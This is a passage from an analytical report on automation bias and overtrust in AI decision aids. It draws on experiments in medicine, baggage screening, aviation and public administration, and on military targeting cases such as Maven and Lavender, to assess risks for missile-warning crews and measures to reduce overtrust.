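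Of the 359 participants in the first experiment, 121 worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, with a short explanation each time.

Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed it 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong.

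The 79.8% exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the tempting answer anyway. A better measure is the drop in accuracy, which was 14.3 percentage points across all the puzzles on which the chatbot was set to be wrong, including those on which people never consulted it. If the chatbot affected answers only on the 52.8% of these puzzles on which people consulted it, it led to about 27 fewer right answers per 100 consultations. The chatbot's right answers raised accuracy by more than its wrong ones lowered it, so if it was right half the time, people with access to it would average about 51% correct, slightly better than people working alone.

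Participants with the chatbot were also more confident than that small gain justified. They rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65.3% for those without it, and their confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers rose. A commander would therefore learn little about whether the chatbot had been right from how sure an analyst seemed.

In the second experiment, with 485 people, some had 30 seconds for each puzzle and the rest had as long as they wanted. On a puzzle without the chatbot, the time limit cut the share of correct answers from 46.9% to 32.6%. But people did not follow wrong advice more often with the limit (72.3% of the time) than without it (74.6%).

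When Shaw and Nave pooled their three experiments, they did find that time pressure roughly tripled the odds that someone given a wrong answer would adopt it rather than reject it and solve the puzzle. The estimate is very imprecise, and the true effect could be anywhere from almost none to a tenfold increase. Much of the effect seems to come from people who rejected the wrong answer but failed to find the right one, a group that grew to 13.8% of cases under the time limit. Some of them may have run out of time, since the researchers counted a missed deadline as a wrong answer.

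*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), the pathology experiment described earlier, also found that time pressure had a modest effect. On a scale from 0 to 1, the experts' reliance on the AI's advice averaged 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it, while their confidence barely changed. Time pressure may do more harm by preventing people from working out a better answer than by making them trust the AI more.

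In their third experiment, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave added a payment for each correct answer and immediate feedback on whether it was right. Participants then rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they received, up from 20.0%. An analyst who reads ship manifests would seldom get such quick feedback and might never learn whether her report was true.

Participants in the experiments could not know for certain that an answer was wrong when they accepted it. A Defense One (2026) article on military AI is therefore mistaken to describe the research as showing that people rely on AI "even when they know it's wrong". The experiments also tested ordinary people on puzzles in a single session. A trained analyst with a career at stake might check more, but her chatbot would probably be right far more than half the time, giving her less reason to check.

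### Maven and the school at Minab

Military officers also use AI to choose targets. The US military's main system for this is Palantir's Maven Smart System. According to another Defense One article (2026), Maven cross-references open and secret information to generate targets, matches weapons to them, and assesses the damage after a strike.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Preliminary findings in early March attributed the strike to outdated targeting information, according to *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*, a Common Dreams article strongly critical of the war.

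NDTV's *'Human Pulled The Trigger, Machine Helped'* summarises a later Bloomberg report that cited officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. The school had stood for almost a decade on land once occupied by a naval unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, but American records still classified the site as a military facility. Personnel entered it into Maven with other possible targets, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day. Officials said that some staff at Central Command, which ran the attack, had relied too much on Maven.

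AI's role in the school strike at Minab has not been established. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, from mid-October 2026, repeats Bloomberg's finding that flawed intelligence, old imagery and over-reliance on AI contributed to the attack. But the Pentagon had not released its report by then, and an official said the investigation was continuing. The headline of Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, goes well beyond this evidence, and Erfan's own text lists staffing cuts and old data alongside AI.

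Stale data is the best-supported of the possible causes, since the preliminary findings and Bloomberg's sources agree on it. An old label could also have misled a planner using a paper file, as the Belgrade bombing shows. Commanders' choices may also have mattered, because they wanted enough targets to paralyse Iran's forces before Iran could respond, and a long list leaves less time to check each entry, especially after staffing cuts.

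Overtrust in the software is harder to establish. Investigators would need to show that staff had recent imagery or other evidence available and did not check it because Maven had recommended the site. If commanders had left staff no time to check, "over-reliance on AI" would describe how the commanders organised the work more than what the staff believed. It would also help to know how often planners without Maven catch an outdated label.

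David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, told NDTV he believed a human had made the decision, "helped by AI with targeting". His account is compatible with Bloomberg's, although NDTV presents them as different stories. Automation bias is a fault in human decisions, so a person's final approval cannot rule it out.

### Lavender and the rules for using it

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described an Israeli system called Lavender in +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that the software rated residents of Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that early in the war it had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants.

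According to these officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred names, found the software about 90% accurate, and then authorised its wide use. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. They also said commanders permitted strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for one junior militant.

The Israeli army disputed this account, saying that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed militants whom soldiers could attack, and that army rules required analysts to examine each target independently. The army may well have had such rules and some officers ignored them, and outsiders cannot tell how common the 20-second check was.

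If the officers' figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 names were wrong. Checking that the target was a man would have removed the women the software had marked by mistake, but not a man who shared a militant's name or used a phone that had once been his.

Much of the reported harm would have come from accepting a known error rate, not from overtrust. A commander who knew that one name in ten was wrong and approved the strikes anyway trusted the software as much as the test justified. He had decided how many mistaken killings to accept, just as he had decided how many civilian deaths to accept in a strike on a correctly identified militant. Officers would be overtrusting the software if they treated each name as certain, or kept citing 90% accuracy after it had begun to mark people on weaker evidence.

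### Many claims instead of silence

Maven and Lavender are meant to produce positive claims, whereas a missile-warning system almost always reports that nothing is happening. A Pentagon official quoted in Manila Bulletin's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) said the aim was to help troops identify targets more quickly. An army can check a sample of the tools' claims and estimate how many are true. The earlier argument that quiet years provide no evidence about a detector's sensitivity therefore applies only to the targets these tools miss.

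When few people in a population belong to an armed group, a small rise in the false-alarm rate can make a target list much less accurate. In a city of a million adults, 20,000 might be members. If software marks 80% of the members and wrongly marks 0.18% of everyone else, 90% of the people it marks will be members. If the false-alarm rate rises to 1%, only 62% will be. An army that tested the software once, on clear cases, could easily miss that change.

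The problem is worse for rare and alarming claims. As with missile alarms in peacetime, most of a chatbot's warnings about nuclear cargo could be false even if it seldom misreads a manifest, because such cargo is rare. An analyst who has seen the chatbot read hundreds of ordinary manifests correctly still has little evidence that its nuclear warnings are reliable. Those warnings are also much more likely than routine readings to be passed up the chain of command.

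The errors may also go unnoticed after a strike. A damage assessment can confirm that a missile destroyed the intended building without revealing that the building was a school. If officers count everyone on a target list who is killed as a militant, they will record the software's mistakes as successes.

AI intelligence reports could also affect how officers interpret a missile warning. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI used outside the nuclear warning system, in conventional sensors and intelligence work, may give leaders false confidence in what they are told. A plausible but false report that an attack was likely could lead an officer to believe a false alarm she would otherwise have doubted.

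## Evidence from medicine, baggage screening, aviation and public administration

Radiologists who screen for breast cancer and officers who X-ray cabin baggage also look for something that is usually absent. But they do encounter real targets, and researchers can add more, then count how many the screeners miss and see whether automation changes that number. Studies of pilots and civil servants examine whether people obey a false alarm and whether they defer to software more than to a human expert.

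### How rarity alone makes people miss targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even without an automated aid. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*, where prevalence means the base rate. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people search cluttered images for tools. When half of the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of them. When only one image in 100 did, they missed 30% and were quicker to answer that nothing was there. Two years later, Wolfe's group used X-ray images of bags and found that people missed 20% of targets when half of the bags contained one, and 46% when one bag in 50 did.

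The extra misses seem to happen because people stop searching sooner and demand more evidence before they call something a target. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of eye-tracking work, reports that people also look at fewer objects in each image as targets become rarer.

Demanding more evidence also reduces false alarms, so it is not always a mistake. Suppose a screener misses 7% of targets and wrongly stops 7% of harmless bags. She then starts to demand more evidence before stopping a bag, and her miss rate rises to 30%. If she can still tell dangerous bags from harmless ones as well as before, a standard bell-curve model puts her new false-alarm rate at about 0.8%. In 1,000 bags with ten targets, she will miss 2.3 more targets on average and stop about 62 fewer harmless bags. The change is worthwhile only if missing a target does less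 than 27 times as much harm as stopping a harmless bag, which may well be true when searching for lost keys but clearly isn't when searching for bombs.

In 2007 Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff argued that many of the misses were slips of the hand, made by people who had got used to pressing the "absent" key and pressed it before they could stop themselves. When participants could correct their last answer, they missed few rare targets. Wolfe's group then gave the same chance to people searching X-ray images of bags, which are harder to search, and these participants still missed many rare targets. Slips therefore explain part of the effect, mainly in easy searches.

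The fullest summary of the evidence, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to answer "absent", but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. Radiologists and security officers did not differ reliably from novices. The average shift is probably an overestimate, because larger studies found smaller shifts and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Most studies used targets in 2% to 5% of images and few went below 1%, so nobody knows how much the effect grows when a target appears once in a million.

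Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when participants were told after every answer whether they were right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, and people come to expect nothing. Baggage screeners seldom get such feedback, because nobody tells them whether a bag they passed was safe, but a missile-warning crew gets it every day that no missiles arrive. If the finding applies to these crews, the daily feedback makes them slower to recognise signs of an attack in the raw data. This is an inference from people who judged hundreds of images in a session, and a crew gets feedback far more slowly.

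### Baggage screeners

American airport officers found 6,737 firearms in 2023 while screening about 858 million passengers, or one for every 127,000. Bombs are much rarer. The firearm count excludes guns that screeners missed. The owner of a missed gun usually flies without incident, and airport staff never learn of the mistake.

Airports depend on tests to estimate how often threats are missed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives a miss rate of up to 95% for baggage screeners. That number comes from undercover tests, reported in 2015, in which American investigators got mock weapons and explosives past checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Some investigators hid the items on their bodies, so the result describes the whole checkpoint and is a poor estimate of how often screeners misread an X-ray.

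Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, tested the X-ray task by itself. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, officers examined five sets of bags for guns, knives and bombs. Threats were rare in every set except the fourth, where the officers found a larger share of them. The improvement carried over into the fifth set. The officers had been trained to recognise these objects, but they did so less reliably when threats were rare. Practice could account for part of the gain, since the fourth set always came after three others and performance did not fall straight back.

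Automation can help screeners find explosives, which are harder to recognise by eye than guns because a block of explosive may look like food or soap. Software can estimate what an object is made of and mark it on the screen. In 2020 David Huegli and colleagues tested professional screeners with such software and varied its reliability. Better software improved the joint performance of screener and machine, but screeners sometimes overruled it and cleared bags in which it had correctly marked an explosive. Frequent false alarms make this problem worse.

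These screeners complied too little with the alarms, the opposite of what we would expect from people who overtrust machines. Their position resembles that of an officer who receives a missile alarm, because most earlier alarms were false and looking at the marked object may not settle whether this one is true. But a screener can have somebody open the bag, which takes a few minutes and gives a definite answer.

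### How breast screening learns of its misses

Mammography, the X-ray examination of the breast, most resembles attack warning among the jobs where misses are well recorded. BCSC's *Screening Mammography Sensitivity, Specificity, & False Negative Rate 2007-2013*, from an American research consortium, covers 1,682,504 examinations and 9,812 cancers, a base rate of about 0.6%. Radiologists caught 8,529 of the cancers and missed 1,283, a sensitivity of 86.9%.

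The predictive values follow the same pattern as the coastal radar's. Radiologists raised about 186,000 false alarms, so only 4.4% of their alarms were correct, compared with 99.9% of their all-clears. Their overall accuracy was 89%, lower than the 99.4% they would have achieved by clearing every woman.

A screening programme can count the cancers it misses because they keep growing. An *interval cancer* is one found after a clear mammogram and before the next screening. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* describes 18 of them in women who had had breast surgery or had marker clips in the breast. Eight were found as a lump, nine on an MRI scan and one by chance on a chest scan. The median delay was 239 days. The AI tool had marked the right spot on only three of the 18 original mammograms.

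An interval cancer isn't necessarily a reader's mistake. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the mammograms of 119 such cases from a Swiss programme. The radiologists judged that 37 showed visible signs of cancer. In the other 82, the tumour may have been too small to see or may have appeared later.

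Measured sensitivity also depends on the length of follow-up. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a British study with 39 months of follow-up, the first radiologist to read each mammogram had a sensitivity of 43.7%, compared with 54.1% for Google's AI system. Much of the gap between these figures and the American 86.9% probably comes from counting cancers found up to three years later.

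Even so, such records let a programme notice changes. A service that examines 100,000 women a year at the American rates can expect about 580 cancers and 76 misses. If new software raised the miss rate from 13% to 20%, misses would rise to about 117, far outside the usual year-to-year variation. A single radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would miss about six cancers instead of four and could easily overlook the difference.

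Radiologists show the low-prevalence effect too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, studied expert readers in a working clinic. According to *Is the human brain wired to miss breast cancer*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, the researchers gradually slipped 50 mammograms with confirmed cancers and 50 without into the normal workflow. Later, six radiologists read all 100 together, so half the cases had cancer. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* (2013) reports that readers missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the later session.

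If each cancer was read once in the clinic, the 30% miss rate means 15 misses out of 50, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 44%. Workload differed as well as prevalence, since clinic readers had a day's work to get through while those in the special session had only the test. The result still fits the laboratory findings, and it comes from experts doing their real job.

### When the computer fails to mark a cancer

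When a computer aid leaves a mammogram unmarked, the radiologist is in the same position as an operator whose detector stays silent. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes that automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine classifies a case as normal.

In 2004 Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues tested this with an early aid that placed prompts on suspicious areas of mammograms. Twenty readers judged 60 sets of mammograms with the aid, and 19 others judged the same sets without it. Half of the sets contained cancer, and the researchers deliberately included many cancers that the aid had got wrong. On cancers where the aid had placed no prompts at all, readers with the aid made the right decision 21% of the time, compared with 46% for readers without it. The two groups were different people, so some of the gap could reflect differences in skill.

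In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten British screening readers judge 60 cases alone and, six weeks later, the same cases with a commercial AI system, while a camera tracked their eyes. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI.

The AI had also wrongly marked 14 healthy cases. The share of these women whom readers correctly cleared, rather than recalled for further tests, rose from 21% to 39%. If readers had deferred to the AI, it should have fallen. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the researchers' view that readers may dismiss a false prompt but be misled by a missing one, and that developers should therefore concentrate on reducing misses.

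The order of the rounds could also explain these results, because every reader did the unaided round first. If readers had become more reluctant to recall women by the second round, they would have caught fewer of the cancers the AI missed and cleared more of the healthy cases it marked, which is what happened. A second group that started with the AI would have helped to separate the two explanations. The changes in eye movements were real but small. On the cancers the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations a second with the AI and 0.47 without it, a drop of 6%. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, says that the visual search "contracted", which is a strong word for a change of that size.

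In an earlier eye-tracking study, twelve radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without AI. Hall (2025) reports that they looked longer at the areas containing lesions and ranked cases by suspicion slightly better with AI, but their sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy cases correctly cleared) did not change. Taib and colleagues used cancers the AI had missed for a quarter of their cases, which the earlier study did not do. The two results suggest that prompts draw readers' eyes to whatever the AI marks, which helps when the mark is right and may hurt when there is no mark.

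Readers also overrule AI when it is right. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined second readers who checked cases after a first reader, sometimes an AI. The second readers missed cancers in 45 readings. In 13 of these they dismissed a cancer the AI had marked, and in the other 32 the first reader had missed the cancer too.

The 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described earlier, tested wrong suggestions instead of missing ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the experiment's AI was simulated and was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use. The experiment is good evidence that radiologists can be misled, but it gives no estimate of how often this happens in clinical use.

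### Whether AI support lowers missed cancers in practice

The best evidence on whether AI does more good than harm comes from the Swedish MASAI trial, since experiments that overload readers with AI errors cannot show this. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI marked suspicious areas and sent each mammogram to either one or two readers. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% went to a single reader.

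The rate of interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The best estimate is a 12% reduction, but the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. So AI support probably reduced missed cancers or left them about the same, while cutting the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

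The rise in sensitivity looks more impressive than the change in interval cancers because it also reflects the extra cancers found at screening. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening, divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The AI group had about 11 fewer interval cancers and roughly 75 more cancers found at screening. If all 75 would otherwise have surfaced before the next screening, interval cancers should have fallen by about 75. Most of the extra cancers must therefore have been growing too slowly to surface in that time. Finding some of them early may save lives, but others might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

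The MASAI trial also cannot rule out automation bias. Suppose there are 100 cancers and an AI marks 85 of them. Without its help, radiologists find 68 of the marked cancers and six of the other 15, for a total of 74. With it, they find 77 of the marked cancers and three of the unmarked ones, for a total of 80. They find half as many unmarked cancers as before, but more cancers overall. The MASAI result is therefore compatible with a drop in detection of unmarked cancers like the one in Alberdi's experiment.

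Large programmes elsewhere also report finding more cancers with AI. In Germany, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and in Denmark it rose from 7.0 to 8.2 while false alarms fell. Neither comparison assigned women at random, and the number of cancers found gives little indication of how many were missed. Pesapane cautions that American clinics widely adopted an earlier generation of computer-aided detection in the 2000s, but later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the expected benefit.

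Each missed cancer had eventually come to light, but it took those studies to reveal the failure. The same thing happened with a model that hundreds of American hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts the first independent evaluation, which covered 38,455 hospital stays. The model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. These figures imply that about 7% of the patients had sepsis, so it was fairly common, and the patients the model missed became visibly ill within days. Doctors still did not know how poorly the model performed, because each saw one patient at a time and nobody had added up the cases.

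The same review describes a possible loss of skill among doctors who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. At four Polish centres, 19 endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. A change in the mix of patients could explain some of the drop. If the loss is real, it matters for any warning crew that must rely on raw data when it doubts its software.

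### False engine fires and missed events in the cockpit

Airline pilots rarely face engine trouble. Twin-engine airliners may generally fly up to three hours from the nearest airport only if their engines shut down in flight no more than about twice per 100,000 engine hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 20,000 hours in such aircraft over a career would experience an average of 0.8 shutdowns.

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on missed events. They gave 80 students a simulated flight task with several gauges to watch. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told this half the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those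 with only the gauges. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

A year earlier, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots missed about 55% of the events that the automation failed to handle or report. In one scenario, a message warned of an engine fire while every other instrument showed a healthy engine. All the pilots who received the false warning shut the engine down, although pilots had said in a questionnaire that such a message would not be enough by itself to confirm a fire. About two-thirds later reported remembering at least one other sign of fire that had not been there.

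The false memories are a serious problem for accident investigators, who often have little besides the operator's account to show which evidence he consulted.

The engine shutdowns are weaker evidence of bias than they seem, because an airliner with two engines can fly on one, whereas an engine fire can destroy it. If shutting down a healthy engine does one-hundredth as much harm as leaving a burning one running, a pilot should shut down an engine whenever the chance of fire exceeds about 1%. The pilots' questionnaire answers weaken this defence, since they had judged it safer to keep a doubtful engine running, but people may reason differently in an emergency than at a desk. The study of pilots also had no group flying without automation, so it cannot show whether unaided pilots would have missed fewer than 55% of the events.

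The student experiment did have such a group, which makes it the stronger evidence on omission errors. Moray and Inagaki object that people may be right to check a good machine rarely, but this is harder to apply here because the students could read the gauges without penalty and knew they were accurate. However, the students met a dozen machine errors in one short session and had nothing at stake. In later experiments, Mosier and Skitka added a second crew member, and crews of two made about as many errors as people working alone. This finding bears on missile warning, where procedures rely heavily on more than one person seeing the same display.

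Airlines learn from both false alarms and missed events. After a false fire warning, mechanics open the engine and find no damage. After a missed event, investigators can read the flight recorder. Airlines share what they learn, so a pilot's training can draw on false fire warnings experienced by thousands of others, even if he never experiences one himself.

### Officials who follow the advice they expected

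In public administration, software may advise on who gets a benefit or whom to investigate for fraud. The base rate of fraud is often unknown because officials mostly investigate the people the software has flagged. People who are wrongly accused can complain, but those who cheat without being flagged have every reason to keep quiet.

In 2023 Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three Dutch experiments on how people use algorithmic advice. Participants decided which teachers' contracts a school should renew. They saw a prediction of each teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or human experts, alongside information that contradicted it. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants did not follow the algorithm more than the experts. The second, with 904 people, gave the same result. But participants were more likely to follow a negative prediction when it matched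 a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the experts. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this *selective adherence*.

In the third experiment, 1,345 civil servants showed neither extra deference to the algorithm nor selective adherence. They took part soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority, partly relying on an algorithm, wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination. That may be right, but selective adherence has appeared in only one of the two experiments that tested for it.

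Their comparison tests whether people rely more on an algorithm than on experts, which is a narrower question than whether people trust software too much. If participants had ignored the contrary information equally often for both, the experiments would have found no difference, although both groups would have relied too much on advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice misled doctors to a similar extent whether it came from an AI or a human expert. In the trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues, people relied more on advice labelled as a machine's, so the label seems to increase trust in some tasks but not in others.

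Selective adherence may affect a warning officer's judgment more than a general respect for machines does. An officer who already expects an attack from a particular country would readily believe an alarm that points there, and might look for faults in one that points to an ally. The officer could then trust the same detector too much in the first case and too little in the second.

### What carries over to attack warning

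The settings differ most in what happens after someone misses a target.

| Setting | How common the target is | What follows a miss | How anyone can measure misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening | About 6 cancers per 1,000 examinations | The cancer usually surfaces within months or years | Count interval cancers |
| Cabin baggage | One gun found per 127,000 passengers | Usually nothing | Send undercover testers |
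| Airliner engines | At most about 2 shutdowns per 100,000 engine hours | The fault shows in flight or at inspection | Read flight recorders and incident reports |
| Benefit fraud | Often unknown | Payments continue | Investigate a random sample of claims |
| Nuclear attack | No case so far | Missiles land | Use simulations and launches that resemble an attack |

The low-prevalence effect probably carries over to any job in which people search images or raw data for signs of an attack. It appears in students, radiologists and security officers, even without automation. This weakens a common argument for having people back up an automated warning system. An officer who inspects the raw data every day and never finds anything may miss a real attack because she does not expect one, even if she completely distrusts the software. She also has less time than a radiologist, because a missile's heat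 signature lasts only minutes. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that a screening image stays in view until the reader moves on, while the signals in traditional studies of watchkeeping are brief.

The evidence on machines that fail to give an alert is weaker. Students with a flight aid, readers with Alberdi's prompts and the readers tested by Taib and colleagues all missed more in these cases. Each study has weaknesses, but the tasks and weaknesses differ, so chance or poor design is unlikely to explain all three results. None of the studies supports a specific estimate of the effect on warning crews, because the machines made errors on a large share of cases and participants encountered those errors within hours.

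The findings on how people respond to alarms carry over least well to threat assessment, because the responses varied so much. Pilots obeyed an alarm and shut down a healthy engine, baggage screeners cleared bags in which the system had correctly marked explosives, and mammography readers dismissed false prompts. Operators' responses seem to depend more on what they stand to lose by obeying an alarm, and how easily they can check it, than on their general attitude to machines.

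The reassuring result from Sweden's MASAI trial cannot simply be extended to attack warning. The trial could show that AI support did not greatly increase missed cancers because about 175 of the women's cancers surfaced after a clear mammogram. A government that added AI to its missile-warning system could count false alarms before and after, but it would have no misses to compare. An enemy, unlike a cancer, would also study the detector and look for a way around it.

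## What reduces overtrust, and what each measure costs

A missile-warning crew has no real missed attacks to learn from, but its commanders can stage simulated attacks and count how many the detector and the crew miss. This would correct mistaken beliefs about the detector's sensitivity. It would help less if the crew has stopped checking the raw data, reads a misleading display or has only one source of information. Researchers have proposed other measures for those problems. All of them take time, money or attention, and some could lead operators to reject true alarms.

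### Inserted test events

The imaginary detector's users would have to wait nearly 8,000 years for the 29 real attacks they need to rule out a sensitivity below 90%. If they simulated one attack a month, they would complete 29 tests in less than two and a half years. They would discover a poor detector much sooner, since one that catches half of all attacks has only about a 3% chance of catching the first five.

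Where engineers insert a simulated signal determines what a test measures. If they feed simulated readings into the software, they test the software and the crew but not the sensor. A simulated alarm on the display tests only the crew. To find out whether a crew relies too much on the absence of an alarm, engineers have to feed in signs of an attack, suppress the alarm, and see whether anybody notices those signs in the raw data.

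Many airports already test screeners during everyday work. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, records whether the screener catches it, and gives feedback (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). At many airports under European Union rules, a screener who catches too few must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

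Inserted tests can also help people find rare targets. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a T or an O among similar letters. In one experiment, 32 students found 68.0% of the targets without inserted tests and 75.6% with them, and their false alarms did not increase significantly. However, the experiment used enough tests to double the share of images with a target from about 20% to 40%.

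In another of these experiments, some students saw the same letter in every test. They got better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other one, although both were equally common in the ordinary images. Eye-tracking suggested that the tests drew people's eyes to objects resembling the letter they had seen most often in tests, rather than making them search more of each image. A crew that practises only against a massed attack by land-based missiles may therefore get no better at noticing a few missiles from a submarine.

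Simpler remedies for missed targets have mostly failed. Becker and colleagues recount experiments in which people kept missing rare targets even when they had to wait before answering, or could see which parts of the image they had not yet looked at. One team eliminated the extra misses that occur when targets are rare by asking people to pick the object most like the target in every image. At an airport, screeners would then have to pick out a suspicious object in every harmless bag. The extra misses returned when another team also asked whether the chosen object was a target.

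Simulated threats can also look different from real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 working screeners to rate 600 test images from their own airport. The screeners judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scenario. In some, the software had pushed the threat through a solid object such as the heel of a shoe. In others, a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. Screeners who learn to look for such oddities will do well on the tests without getting better at finding real weapons.

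These flaws cannot have inflated the airport's scores much. Its screeners caught 88% of the test threats, so even if they caught all of the unrealistic ones, they still caught about 82% of the rest. A greater worry is that the stored threats may not resemble what a real attacker would bring.

Simulated missile attacks have the same weakness, because nobody has a recording of a real one. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) points out that simulations for training early-warning software depend on intelligence about enemy missiles. Software fitted too closely to Russian and Chinese missiles might misclassify a new North Korean one. If exercise writers use the same intelligence, the software and the crew could pass every test and still fail against that missile.

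People could also mistake a test for an attack, as they did at NORAD in November 1979. At an airport, the software can reveal the test as soon as the screener answers, before anyone has evacuated a terminal. In a warning centre, it would have to do so before other people act on the officer's report.

The crew could also mistake a real attack for a test. With one test a month and one attack every 274 years, they would see about 3,300 simulated attacks for every real one, and could easily come to treat the next alarm as another exercise. Labeling simulations as tests would keep them from causing panic, but an enemy who could forge the label could use it to hide an attack.

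### Practising with failures

Simulated attacks can show that a detector misses things, but an operator who knows this may still check it less and less. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether experiencing failures during training helps. Twenty-four engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults, and the researchers analysed the results of 23 of them.

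The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. During an hour of practice, it missed two of ten faults for half of them and caught all ten for the rest. In the main test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% missed that fault too, compared with 18% of those who had practised with misses. The groups were small, and these percentages probably represent 8 of 10 students and 2 of 11.

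When the aid missed another fault later in the test, about one in five students in each group missed it too. The students who had only heard the warning had apparently learned from the first failure. Practice with failures therefore made a difference at the aid's first miss, which matters most to a missile-warning crew.

The training also made students check more when nothing was wrong. They opened about 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 for the other group. A crew with several screens to watch would have to take that attention from something else.

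Practising with missed faults did not stop students from following wrong diagnoses. For the last fault, the aid recommended the wrong repair, and 74% of the students carried it out, with no real difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the aid instead gave wrong diagnoses during practice. Those participants checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not check the system more while the aid was silent. Trainers who want to reduce both omission and commission errors therefore need to include both missed faults and wrong diagnoses in practice.

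It is less clear how long the benefit lasts. In a later experiment, researchers tested 45 people a week after training them. Those who had trained with an aid that missed faults were still very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis, and the differences in trust that the training had created disappeared during the three-hour test.

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Manzey was also among the researchers who found that practice with failures reduced omission errors. Both can be true if training makes errors less common without eliminating them.

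Training with failures can also mislead operators about how often a system fails. The students saw the aid miss a fifth of the practice faults because the researchers chose that proportion. A crew trained with the same proportion may conclude that its own detector misses a fifth of all attacks, which could be far too high or too low. Instructors can reduce this risk by telling the crew how often the detector failed in tests and why the exercise contains more failures.

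### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

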